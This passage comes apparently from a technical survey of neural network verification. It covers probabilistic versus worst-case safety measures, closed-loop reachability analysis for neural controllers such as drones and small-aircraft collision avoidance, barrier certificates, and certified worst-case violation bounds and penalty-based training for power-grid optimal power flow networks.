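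Some requirements are also inherently about frequencies. For example, one fairness rule that Boetius and colleagues verify requires a network to approve disadvantaged applicants at least 80 per cent as often as advantaged ones. A single applicant cannot violate this rule, so it has no worst-case input.

The main objection to a probability is that it depends on the assumed input distribution. For the small network with the limit at 1.5, v* is +0.5 under any of the following assumptions about how inputs are distributed over the square:

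| Assumed inputs | Probability of an unsafe output |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the square | 14% |
| Independent Gaussians centred on 0 with standard deviation 1/3, cut off at ±1 | 1.1% |
| Always within 0.1 of (0.9, 0) in each coordinate | 100% |

A guarantee that the computation is correct doesn't cover this assumption. A designer can prove that 1.1 per cent of the input set leads to unsafe outputs and still underestimate how often they occur by a factor of ninety, if the system's inputs are mostly near (0.9, 0).

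An even spread is a particularly doubtful assumption when the network has many inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 enlarges the input set for a digit image by tens of orders of magnitude. Almost all of the larger set's volume is therefore outside the smaller one. A network could misclassify every image in the smaller set, which contains the images closest to the original, and still have an unsafe share of practically zero in the larger set.

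A low probability can also be unacceptable if the unsafe outputs have severe consequences. At 0.0009 per cent, a million independent encounters would be expected to produce about nine unsafe outputs, which may be tolerable if each leads to a slightly early turn but not if each leads to a collision. The unsafe share is the same in both cases.

A worst-case bound is therefore more useful when an adversary can choose the inputs, when nobody knows their distribution, or when a single violation would be intolerable. A probability is more useful when a known rate of violations is tolerable and there are good data on the inputs. It can also help engineers decide which of several unsafe networks to repair first.

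A designer can combine depth and extent by asking how likely the output is to exceed the limit by at least a given amount. For the small network with evenly spread inputs and the limit at 1.5, the answers are:

| Excess over the limit | Share of inputs that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 or more | 14.1% |
| 0.25 or more | 6.6% |
| 0.4 or more | 2.6% |
| more than 0.5 | 0 |

Any method that bounds the unsafe share can compute each row by raising the limit. A different input distribution would change the percentages, but the share would still reach zero just above an excess of v* = 0.5, as long as the distribution gives every part of the square some probability.

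## What changes when the network steers a system over many steps?

When a network controls a physical system, it reads the system's state, such as an aircraft's position and speed, and its output helps determine the next state, which becomes its next input. In this closed loop, a bound on one output is not enough to tell whether the system stays safe, because danger can build up over many steps.

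### The loop and its worst case

Write x_t for the state at step t, π for the network and f for the dynamics, which give the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

The input set is now a set X_0 of starting states. Applying the loop once to every state in X_0 gives the reachable set R_1, applying it to R_1 gives R_2, and so on. The unsafe set contains states too, such as those in which two aircraft collide. Over a horizon of T steps, the worst-case violation is

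v* = max of s(x_t) over all starting states in X_0 and all t from 0 to T.

If the score s is the signed distance and the system is safe, −v* is the smallest distance to the unsafe set at any step.

The small network can serve as a controller. Suppose the wind pushes a drone 0.2 metres towards a wall at every step, and the network pushes it back by a quarter of its output. The drone's position p is the first input and the second input stays at 0, so y = 2·ReLU(p) and

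next p = p + 0.2 − ReLU(p)/2.

The drone starts between 0 and 1, and the wall is at 1.5. Positions never become negative, so a drone at position p always moves next to 0.5·p + 0.2. The furthest possible position falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and the drone approaches 0.4 from every starting position. The closest it can be to the wall is at the starting position 1, so v* = −0.5 for any horizon.

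### How small errors grow

A verifier usually computes a set that is somewhat too large at each step and starts the next step from that set. Whether the errors build up depends on the system. Suppose every step adds an over-estimate of 0.1 metres, and the system multiplies existing differences between positions by a factor a. After t steps the total error is 0.1·(1 + a + … + a^(t−1)) metres:

| Factor a | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
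|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Suppose a drone actually stays at least half a metre from the wall. With a = 1, the computed set touches the wall after five steps, and with a = 1.2 it passes the wall after four. With a = 0.5, the error stays below 0.2, so the verifier can prove safety for any number of steps.

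### Analysing the network and the dynamics together

A simple method bounds the network's output, then pairs every output within those bounds with every possible state. For the first drone, positions from 0 to 1 give pushes from 0 to 0.5. The method therefore includes a drone at position 1 that receives no push, although the network outputs a push of 0 only at position 0. The furthest computed position rises to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.6, which is beyond the wall. The true furthest position at that step is 0.475.

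The real loop halves differences between positions, because the network pushes harder when the drone is further out. The separate analysis loses this connection between position and push, so it adds an error at every step and leaves out the damping that would have shrunk earlier errors.

The Reach-LP method in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) keeps the connection between the state and the network's output. It uses CROWN to bound the output above and below by linear functions of the state, then substitutes these functions into the dynamics. To bound the drone's next position from above, it uses the lower bound on the push, since a weaker push leaves the drone further out. For positions from 0 to 1, both neurons are active and the bound is exact, so the substitution gives 0.5·p + 0.2 and a furthest position of 0.7.

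Relaxing the neurons generally gives, for each direction of interest, a linear function of the current state that bounds how far the next state can go in that direction. A linear program maximises this function over the current set, or a short formula does so if the set is a box. The method uses these maxima to enclose the next set in a box or a polytope with chosen side directions, then repeats the calculation from that shape. Each step introduces some error from the relaxed neurons and the enclosing shape.

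Reach-LP can also tighten its relaxations by dividing the starting set into parts, following each part on its own and taking the union of the results. Even in the separate analysis of the drone, splitting the starting positions at 0.5 delays the false collision from the third step to the fifth, but doesn't prevent it.

Everett and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a standard model that tracks position and velocity while the controller sets the acceleration. They trained the network on 2,420 examples from a model predictive controller. Reach-SDP, an earlier method, also analyses the network and dynamics together, but it solves semidefinite programs instead of linear ones.

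| Method | Network and dynamics | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | together | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | together | 0.263 | 34 |

The paper reports that partitioned Reach-LP has one fifth of the error of unpartitioned Reach-SDP and takes 150 times less computing time, though the table's figures give ratios of about 6 and 160. When both use partitioning, Reach-SDP is still almost three times tighter, but it takes 11 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, about 2,500 times as long. Reach-LP may therefore be the only one of the two that is fast enough for a system that must check its own safety while running.

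Reach-LP can also account for bounded sensor noise and for disturbances to the motion by using their worst values at each step. The linear bounds on the control signal may exceed what the motors can deliver, so the method adds two ReLU layers that clip the signal to the motors' limits. These layers reproduce the limits exactly, but the verifier must also relax them, which can loosen the result.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

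Forward analysis determines where the system can go from given starting states. Backward analysis starts from a set of final states and finds the states that lead there, which is useful when nobody has yet decided where the system may start. Without a network, the two problems differ only by a change of variables, but a network's calculation can't be run in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any input that is zero or negative, and the weight matrices may have no inverse.

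Everett and colleagues distinguish two backward sets. The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted control leads to the target, while the backprojection set contains only those from which the network's own control does. For the drone, suppose the target is the unsafe set p ≥ 1.5. If the controller could choose any push, including none, the drone could reach the wall in one step from 1.3 or beyond. With the network in control, the next position, 0.5·p + 0.2, reaches 1.5 only if p is at least 2.6, which is behind the wall. Since no safe position leads to the wall in one step, a drone that starts in a safe position never reaches it.

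The paper's algorithm first ignores the network and finds a box around the backreachable set. It then relaxes the network over this box and keeps the states that lead to the target for every output the relaxation permits. This gives an inner approximation of the backprojection set, which suits a goal because every state in it certainly reaches the target. The paper also offers the framework for collision sets, but an inner approximation may leave out some states that lead to a collision, so it can't prove that the states outside it are safe. That requires an outer approximation, which contains every state that leads to a collision.

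Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute backward sets exactly or as outer approximations. A recurrent network keeps a memory, called a hidden state, between steps, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. In their setting, one recurrent network models the physical system and another controls it, and the two combine into a single recurrent network with ReLU neurons.

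One method computes a set of pairs, each consisting of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the first state in each pair to the permitted starting states gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the second to the unsafe set gives the states that lead there. The same computation serves both purposes and can be reused for new starting or target sets.

The pairs form a hybrid zonotope. Earlier work often unrolled a recurrent network into one large feedforward network with a copy for each step. Zhang and Xu avoid the unrolling, but each unstable neuron still adds a two-valued variable at each step, so long horizons remain difficult. To limit the growth, they cap the number of these variables, keep the neurons with the largest relaxation triangles exact, and relax the rest. For an input range from l to u, the triangle's area is −l·u/2, or 2 for each neuron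 in the small network.

A higher maximum can only shrink the computed set, and the set becomes exact once the maximum covers every unstable neuron. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a recurrent network of ten hidden neurons that imitates a controlled double integrator for five steps. Later weights can cancel or magnify a triangle's error, so a large triangle doesn't always have a large effect on the final set. Even an exact set is exact only for the network that models the physical system, so the real system can leave the set if that model is wrong.

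### Unreliable advisories without a collision

In collision avoidance, verifying a network alone can give a very different result from verifying the closed loop it controls. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. They trained 50 networks to replace a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. Together the networks take up 792 kilobytes and choose the table's preferred advisory in 94.4 per cent of its states.

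They first evaluated the networks on their own. Within boxes where the table always gives the same advisory, they measured the share of the volume where the network provably gives that advisory too. For 45 networks, they sampled about 1 per cent of the boxes. The median share was 99.66 per cent, but one network reached only 67.03 per cent, and every network gave a different advisory from the table for some inputs.

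They then analysed the horizontal motion of the two aircraft. A near collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose their vertical separation. The method divides the possible encounters into small cells and repeats three steps for each second of flight:

1. For each reachable cell, a verifier finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
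2. The equations of motion give all the places where the intruder could be one second later, relative to the drone.
3. Every cell that overlaps these places becomes reachable.

The analysis starts 100 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, with every cell reachable, and keeps adding intruders at the edge of sensor range. The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million, Irfan and colleagues proved that no near collision is reachable and that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart when vertical separation is lost.

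This proof assumes that both aircraft fly at constant speed, that the intruder never turns and that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. Allowing each turn rate to vary by up to δ degrees per second reduces the separation they can prove:

| δ (degrees per second) | Networks (ft) | Original table (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 |

At δ = 0.2, the proof fails for the networks, but this doesn't show that they can cause a near collision. The table also doesn't prove that the networks keep aircraft further apart than the lookup table does, because the distances are guaranteed minimums and one may be looser than the other.

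The local errors did not lead to a near collision because each advisory lasts only one second and the network can correct it in the next. Some of the inputs with wrong advisories may also never arise in flight. At δ = 0.1, the same analysis could guarantee only 410 feet even for a network that copied the table perfectly and so passed every local test. Testing the network alone can show where its advisories differ from the table's, but judging whether the differences matter requires analyzing the aircraft's motion.

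The closed-loop result depends just as much on the model of that motion. "Clear of conflict" lets the drone manoeuvre freely, but in the model it flies almost straight. The paper describes strong turns as 3.0 degrees per second but models them as 3.5, a difference larger than the variation the proof allows. The main results also cover only one pair of speeds, 186 feet per second for the drone and 142 for the intruder.

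In a second set of encounters, the aircraft start at the same altitude and at the maximum horizontal distance. For these encounters, the method proved that the networks keep the aircraft at least 820 feet apart, even at δ = 0.5. Irfan and colleagues suggest that intruders starting above or below the drone are harder for the method to handle, and that a finer grid could help.

### Guarantees without a time limit

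A proof for 100 steps doesn't cover step 101. A forward-invariant set covers all future steps, because a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If the set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the system is always safe, and it stays at least as far from the unsafe set as the distance between the two sets.

For the drone, one step takes every position between 0 and 1 to a position between 0.2 and 0.7. All the new positions lie within the original interval, so the same argument applies to every later step. This one calculation shows that the drone always stays at least 0.5 metres from the wall.

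In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) use α,β-CROWN for this check. They combine the controller and the physical system into one function that maps a state to the state one control period later. If α,β-CROWN proves that this function maps a box into itself, the box is forward-invariant at the control steps, but motion between steps needs a separate argument. They take the controller as fixed, as it would be if a manufacturer submitted it to a regulator for approval, whereas earlier work often trained the controller and its safety certificate together.

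α,β-CROWN needs a box, but the invariant sets of nonlinear systems often have curved boundaries. In a system that spirals towards a resting point, for example, a trajectory that starts at a corner of the box may leave the box before the spiral shrinks enough. Song and colleagues train a second network, which can be reversed exactly, to change the coordinates so that a chosen box is likely to be invariant. α,β-CROWN then checks the box in the new coordinates. If the check succeeds, reversing the transformation turns the box into a curved invariant set in the original coordinates. A badly trained transformation makes the check fail, but can't produce a false proof.

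The method found invariant sets for all 45 test systems, while the comparison method found none. The comparison method was adapted from one designed for a different problem, in which the controller can change during training, so its failure is weak evidence about other possible approaches. To be useful, an invariant set must contain the starting states that matter and stay clear of the unsafe set. The drone, for example, has a tiny invariant set between 0.39 and 0.41, which cannot be used to prove anything about a drone that starts at 0.8.

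A barrier certificate gives a similar guarantee through a function B of the state. B must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may take it from zero or below to a positive value. For the drone, B(p) = p − 1 works because it is at most 0 at the start and at least 0.5 at the wall, and a drone at or below position 1 never moves above that position.

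### Probabilities when a proof fails

Random disturbances can make a proof of complete safety impossible. Reachable sets are then less informative, because they include a state whether the system reaches it half the time or once in a billion runs. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell.

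One example is an agent on a slippery floor with a pit. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 70 per cent and in each of the other three with probability 10 per cent. A verifier finds all the actions the network could choose within a cell. For each action, it assumes that every outcome leads to the most dangerous cell that outcome could reach. If those four cells have bounds of 0.1, 1, 0.2 and 0, with the first in the chosen direction, the action's bound is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.19. The verifier gives the original cell the highest bound among its possible actions and repeats the calculation over all cells.

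The bound can be too high for two reasons. The network may choose several actions across a cell, although it chooses only one in each state, and different states in a cell may lead to different next cells. Smaller cells reduce both errors. To limit computation, the method mainly splits cells where the network's action changes and where the risk is high.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends barrier certificates instead of computing probabilities cell by cell. Its tool, UniQQ, first looks for a certificate of complete safety under sensor noise. If it finds none within a time limit, it looks for certificates that bound the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is too small to be useful, it computes bounds for a limited number of steps.

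For the second stage, B must never be negative and must be at least 1 at every unsafe state. Outside the unsafe set, B's average value after a step must not exceed its current value. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most B's starting value, because a higher probability would require B's average to rise. If B starts at 0.05, for example, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 95 per cent. A second certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of safety.

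Over an infinite horizon, even rare failures become likely. A system with an independent 0.1 per cent risk at each step survives 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. The third stage therefore lets the average of B rise by up to c per step. If B is at least 1 in the unsafe set, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

1 − B(x_0) − c·T.

With B(x_0) = 0.05 and c = 0.001, this guarantees at least an 85 per cent probability of staying safe for 100 steps, but gives no useful guarantee after 950. Another type of certificate gives a bound that changes exponentially with time. In the paper's tests, this bound became tighter than the linear one over longer horizons.

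UniQQ represents B as a neural network and trains it to satisfy these conditions. A separate check then covers all states, using a grid and a limit on how much B can change between grid points. If the check fails, the tool adds the failing states to the training data and tries again. Adding training terms based on simulations tightened the lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average, according to the results section, though the introduction gives that figure as a maximum. The simulations can't make the final bounds false, because the tool must still validate the certificate.

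Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four control tasks. For a cart that balances a pole, UniQQ proved complete safety when measurements had no noise. With noise of up to 0.01 in each measurement, it succeeded only after the conditions were relaxed to cover two steps at a time. With noise of up to 0.03 it found no proof, and none was possible, because simulations produced 207 failures. When UniQQ computed probabilities, searching for the two-step certificates took about 25 per cent less time on average, but the resulting bounds were looser.

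The published probability bounds are averages over 10,000 random starting states, so they can be high even when some starts are dangerous. If 99 per cent of starting states are certainly safe and the rest have a 50 per cent chance of staying safe, the average is still 99.5 per cent. A guarantee for every permitted start has to use the largest value of B over the whole starting set.

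## What have worst-case violation figures been used for?

The worst-case violation v* is easiest to interpret in power grids, where it is measured in megawatts. Researchers first measured how far neural networks exceed the limits of generators and lines, then trained networks to exceed them less. Related methods, mostly from robotics, also use the size of a violation in training, and some end with a proof of safety.

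### Why a network might replace a power-grid solver

Grid operators must constantly decide how much each power station should generate. Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. The full version, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages and is nonlinear, so it takes a long time to solve. The DC version treats voltage magnitudes as constant, which turns the problem into a linear program. Even that can be too slow when supply and demand are uncertain and an operator must check many scenarios. A neural network can learn to predict generator outputs directly from demand, and early networks of this kind were about 100 times faster than a DC solver. But because a network only imitates solutions that respect the limits and doesn't enforce them as a solver does, its outputs can exceed them.

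In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed worst-case violations for neural networks for DC optimal power flow. Their generator score is the largest amount, in megawatts, by which any generator exceeds its maximum or falls below its minimum. Their line score is the largest overload on any line. Both scores are zero when no limit is violated, so they don't measure how much margin remains. Because the flow on each line is a linear function of generation and demand, a single MILP can encode both the neural network and the grid.

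The network doesn't predict the output of the generator at the "slack bus", which supplies whatever power the others don't, so that generation always equals demand.

### What 100,000 samples missed

Venzke and colleagues used seven test grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For every grid they solved 100,000 random demand scenarios and trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They then compared the worst violation among all the samples with the worst that the MILP found. The figures are in megawatts, averaged over the five networks:

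| Buses | Loads | Generators, sampled | Generators, MILP | Lines, sampled | Lines, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

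On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in each test scenario averaged 8 MW. The worst sample reached 149 MW, but the MILP found a violation of 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand.

For generators, the ratio of the MILP figure to the sampled one rises steadily from 1.1 on the smallest grid to 7.7 on the largest. The worst cases lie on the boundary of the input set, and random scenarios rarely come near it when there are many loads. For example, if the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid were all the same size, total demand in almost every random scenario would be between 75 and 85 per cent of its maximum.

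The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, because it absorbs the other generators' errors. If the network sets each of 18 other generators 10 MW too low, the slack generator has to produce an extra 180 MW. In 24 of the 35 networks, the most overloaded line was connected directly to the slack bus.

The MILP took 1.4 minutes on average, after 3.4 minutes of bound tightening. Part of this speed came from a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of any neuron that was always active or always inactive in the samples, which on average removed 56.5 per cent of the neurons' 0-or-1 variables. A neuron that never switched in 100,000 samples may still switch at some untested demand, and the MILP then leaves that demand out. Each MILP figure is still a violation that some permitted demand produces, so the samples did miss it. But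 the true worst case could be higher, and the zero for lines on the 57-bus grid is proven only if none of the fixed neurons can switch.

They also compared the network's decisions with the optimal ones by adding the optimality conditions to the MILP. On the 118-bus grid, a generator's setting could be wrong by 266 per cent of its operating range, compared with 35 per cent in the samples. Yet the extra cost never exceeded 1.6 per cent of the cost at full demand. Low cost is weak evidence that a network is safe, because breaking a limit can make electricity cheaper. These larger MILPs did not finish within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

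### Training with the physics of the grid

Training a network only to match solved examples does not specifically discourage rare, large violations. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, therefore added penalties to the training loss. Three of the penalties covered only generator limits. One grew with the violation, one with its square and one with its exponential. Squaring puts more weight on large violations, so the penalty for a 10 MW violation is 100 times the penalty for a 1 MW violation, instead of ten times.

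The fourth penalty used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a DC solution satisfies exactly when it is optimal. They include the line limits and involve a multiplier for each limit, which a second set of hidden layers predicts during training. Because the penalty needs no solved examples, half of the 100,000 scenarios could be demands without a known solution.

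After training, a MILP gave these worst-case violations in megawatts:

| Penalty | 39 buses, generators | 39 buses, lines | 118 buses, generators | 118 buses, lines | 162 buses, generators | 162 buses, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 146 | 572 | 252 | 1,725 | 1,224 |
| Violation | 265 | 63 | 246 | 131 | 861 | 1,193 |
| Squared | 195 | 68 | 209 | 94 | 792 | 1,209 |
| Exponential | 144 | 87 | 177 | 114 | 672 | 657 |
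| KKT | 133 | 54 | 209 | 95 | 696 | 475 |

The simplest penalty cut the worst generator violation by at least 25 per cent on every grid, as the paper reports, and by half or more on the two larger ones. The paper adds that the higher-order penalties achieved a further reduction of at least 20 per cent in all cases. That is true of the exponential penalty, but squaring achieved only 15 and 8 per cent on the larger grids. On the 162-bus grid, the first two penalties hardly changed the worst line overload. (The printed formula for the generator penalty has its signs reversed and would penalise generators for staying within their limits.)

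The remaining violations are too large to ignore. Even the smallest violation achieved for generators on the 162-bus grid is 672 MW, or 9 per cent of maximum demand.

Average performance can get worse while the worst case improves. On the 118-bus grid, the exponential penalty cut the worst generator violation from 572 to 177 MW, but the average over test scenarios rose from 0.66 to 3.23 MW and the mean prediction error from 0.68 to 1.01 per cent. The paper reports test averages but no sampled maxima, so one can't tell how much of the worst-case improvement would have shown up in sampling.

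Training with penalties took almost three times as long. According to the paper's text, the KKT penalty also improved the worst-case cost on all three grids, but in its table the largest extra cost on the 162-bus grid rose from 58 to 69 per cent.

### Penalising certified violations in AC power flow

Giraud and colleagues penalise a bound that covers the whole input set, whereas the penalties above apply to individual demand scenarios. At each training step, CROWN computes a certified upper bound on the violation of each limit, and the average of these bounds becomes part of the loss. CROWN's calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce this average.

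The AC equations make this harder because power is a product of voltage and current. McCormick relaxation encloses a product of two variables between flat surfaces, using only the range of each variable. If both range from −1 to 1, it allows their product to be anything from −1 to 1 even when both are zero. Halving both ranges narrows that interval to between −0.25 and 0.25. Training therefore begins without certified penalties, adds those for voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and adds those for generator power after 300, when the ranges used in the products should be narrower.

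Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds of network. A "power network" predicts each generator's output and voltage, and a conventional solver then computes the state of the rest of the grid. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all the currents and powers. CROWN can propagate bounds through these formulas but not through the solver's repeated corrections, so it can bound line flows only for the voltage network.

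They trained both kinds on four grids, with and without the certified penalty, and ran each network on 5,000 test scenarios. They computed the final bounds using α,β-CROWN with a binary search on the limit. The table gives the range in which the worst violation of a generator's active-power limit must lie, from the sampled maximum to the certified upper bound. Violations are in per unit (pu), and 1 pu of power in these test grids is normally 100 MW.

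| Buses | Power network | Power network, penalised | Voltage network | Voltage network, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 to 2.37 | 0 to 1.31 | 0.10 to 68.89 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| 118 | 0 to 6.06 | 0 to 1.14 | 1.21 to 70.98 | 1.48 to 2.32 |
| 300 | 0 to 29.73 | 0 to 16.50 | 3.80 to 171.85 | 3.70 to 17.20 |
| 793 | 0 to 38.86 | 0 to 4.11 | 0.75 to 3,820 | 0.76 to 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that sampling misses the worst cases. It probably does, but unlike the MILP figures of 2020, these upper bounds don't come with a demand that produces a violation of that size. The bound of 3,820 pu is about 382,000 MW, on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW. Nearly all of that must be slack in the bound, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to loose relaxations and searches that timed out after 100 or 300 seconds.

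The certified penalty lowered every guaranteed upper bound on violations, often enormously. The sampled maxima hardly improved, and for the voltage network they rose slightly on three of the four grids. The figures don't prove that v* itself went down, because the penalised network's upper bound isn't below the unpenalised network's sampled maximum in any row of the table. The paper claims a reduction in the bound of at least 55 per cent for the power networks, but the table gives about 45 per cent on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids.

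The voltage network's certified bound on line-flow violations fell from 10.96 pu to zero on the 57-bus grid, and to between 0.61 and 2.12 pu on the others. The bound of zero proves that the predicted voltages never overload a line on the 57-bus grid. However, those voltages correspond to slightly different demands from the real ones, matching active power at individual buses to 98.4 per cent on average, so the proof doesn't quite cover the grid the operator would be running.

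The certified bound on voltage violations in the 793-bus grid fell from 53 to 0.35 pu. That is still large, since normal voltage is about 1 pu, and Giraud and colleagues accept that operators might need a lower figure.

They describe the effect on accuracy as limited. The power networks' costs were unchanged, and the voltage networks' costs got worse on two grids and better on one. The match with demand at individual buses worsened more on the 793-bus grid, falling from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power (the part that supports voltages but does no useful work). Training the voltage network for that grid took 28 hours instead of 20, while the power networks took about as long as before. The voltage networks ran at least 6,780 times faster than the AC solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power networks, which still need a solver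 for the final step.

The penalty is an average over all limits, so training can leave a few large violations. In the penalised voltage network for the 118-bus grid, over 70 per cent of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5 per cent of capacity, but one generator had a certified violation of 10.83 per cent.

### Training until two sets no longer overlap

Training can also use the overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe set. A yes-or-no test for overlap provides no useful gradient, so the test has to return a number that changes smoothly with the network's weights.

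*Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) represents the network's reachable output set and the unsafe set as constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose multipliers must satisfy linear equations. The overlap of two constrained zonotopes is also a constrained zonotope. A linear program finds the smallest v for which the overlap still contains a point when all multipliers lie between −v and v. The normal range is −1 to 1, so the sets overlap exactly when v is at most 1. The training loss is 1 − v, which is positive when they overlap.

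The small network's outputs range from 0 to 2. If outputs from 1.5 to 2.5 are unsafe, the two intervals just touch, at about 1.67, when both are shrunk around their centres to two thirds of their length. So v = 2/3 and the loss is 1/3.

The method computes the reachable set exactly, so once training brings the loss below zero for every piece of the set, the network is safe and needs no separate verification. In the paper's one example, a network with ten hidden neurons learned a function with two inputs and two outputs while avoiding an unsafe box. The error on the training data rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127. Some of that increase was unavoidable because some of the function's values lie inside the box. At the input (1, 1), for example, both outputs should be about 1.84, and the box covers values from 1 to 2.

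The main drawback was that training took about five hours, compared with half a second without the safety requirement, because the number of pieces can double with every neuron.

### Scaling the input set

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) avoids listing the pieces by using hybrid zonotopes, which can also represent non-convex input and unsafe sets.

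One way to measure a violation is to scale the input set. In a scaled hybrid zonotope, a chosen group of the continuous multipliers ranges from −r to r instead of −1 to 1, and everything else stays the same. When that group describes the input set, r = 0.5 halves the set and r = 2 doubles it. The measure r* is the smallest r for which some input in the scaled set gives an unsafe output. The network is safe exactly when r* is greater than 1, and the loss is 1 − r*.

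For the small network, r* equals the largest tolerated disturbance of the point (0, 0). With the limit at 1.5, r* = 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. With the limit at 2.5, r* = 1.25 and the network is safe. Because r* measures how much the inputs can change safely, a steep network can have an r* just below 1 and still produce a very large violation.

Computing r* exactly requires solving a MILP, whose solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so gradient descent can have no direction to follow. Chung and Kousik therefore let the binary multipliers take intermediate values and train on the resulting linear program, with an added smoothing term. Without that term, the relaxed value of r is never above r*, so the training loss can stay positive after the network has become safe. An exact MILP check every five steps detects this and ends the training, so the finished network is proven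 safe even when the training loss could not have proved it.

They reused the function and unsafe box from the 2021 paper:

| Hidden neurons | New method (s) | 2021 method (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1,598 |
| 30 | 0.11 | timed out |
| 240 | 47.9 | – |

For the largest networks, computing gradients took nearly all the time, and each exact check took between 0.3 and 1.4 seconds. The networks in these timing tests were trained on the safety loss alone, with no term to keep them close to the original function, so the tests don't show how much accuracy is lost by making a network safe. The paper notes that a network that always gives the same safe output would meet the requirement but be useless.

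In a second test, the method trained a controller for a double integrator so that the system never leaves a non-convex region. Training took 625 steps and 12.6 seconds, although the controller had only three hidden neurons, and the result was very sensitive to the settings. Scaling all nine of the region's continuous multipliers instead of five gave an empty set for every r below 1 and a useless gradient. A third test trained a policy for parking a drifting car between obstacles. It used a neural network to model the car's unknown dynamics and estimated the network's error by sampling, so the proof applies to the real car only if that estimate is large enough.

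### Controllers that may fail by a limited amount

A completely safe controller may not exist, or training may be unable to find one. In that case, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (*Failing with Grace*, 2021) settle for a limit on how unsafe the controller can be. Their controller steers a polygonal robot around obstacles. It first learns from examples of safe journeys, which can make it safe near those journeys but not necessarily elsewhere.

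One method for retraining a robot's controller divides the robot's possible states into cells. For each cell, interval bounds on the controller's output give a box that contains every state the robot could reach in one step. The overlap between this box and the unsafe states measures the cell's possible violation, and retraining penalises it.

Some of the overlap may come from loose bounds. In the drone example, separate bounds for a cell of positions from 0 to 1 allowed a next position of up to 1.2, when the true maximum was 0.7. If the wall stood at 1.1, the computed range would overlap it by 0.1. Splitting the cell at 0.5 lowers the furthest computed position to 0.95, which removes the overlap without retraining. Vlantis and colleagues use the overlap to decide which cells to split or merge, so they don't have to divide cells far from any obstacle.

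If every overlap reaches zero, the controller is safe from every state the cells cover. Otherwise, the remaining overlaps show where a collision could occur and put an upper limit on its extent. Because retraining changes the weights, these limits apply to the final controller only if someone recomputes them for it. The penalty can conflict with the term that keeps the controller close to the example journeys, so a safer controller may follow the examples less closely.

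### Repairing one counterexample at a time

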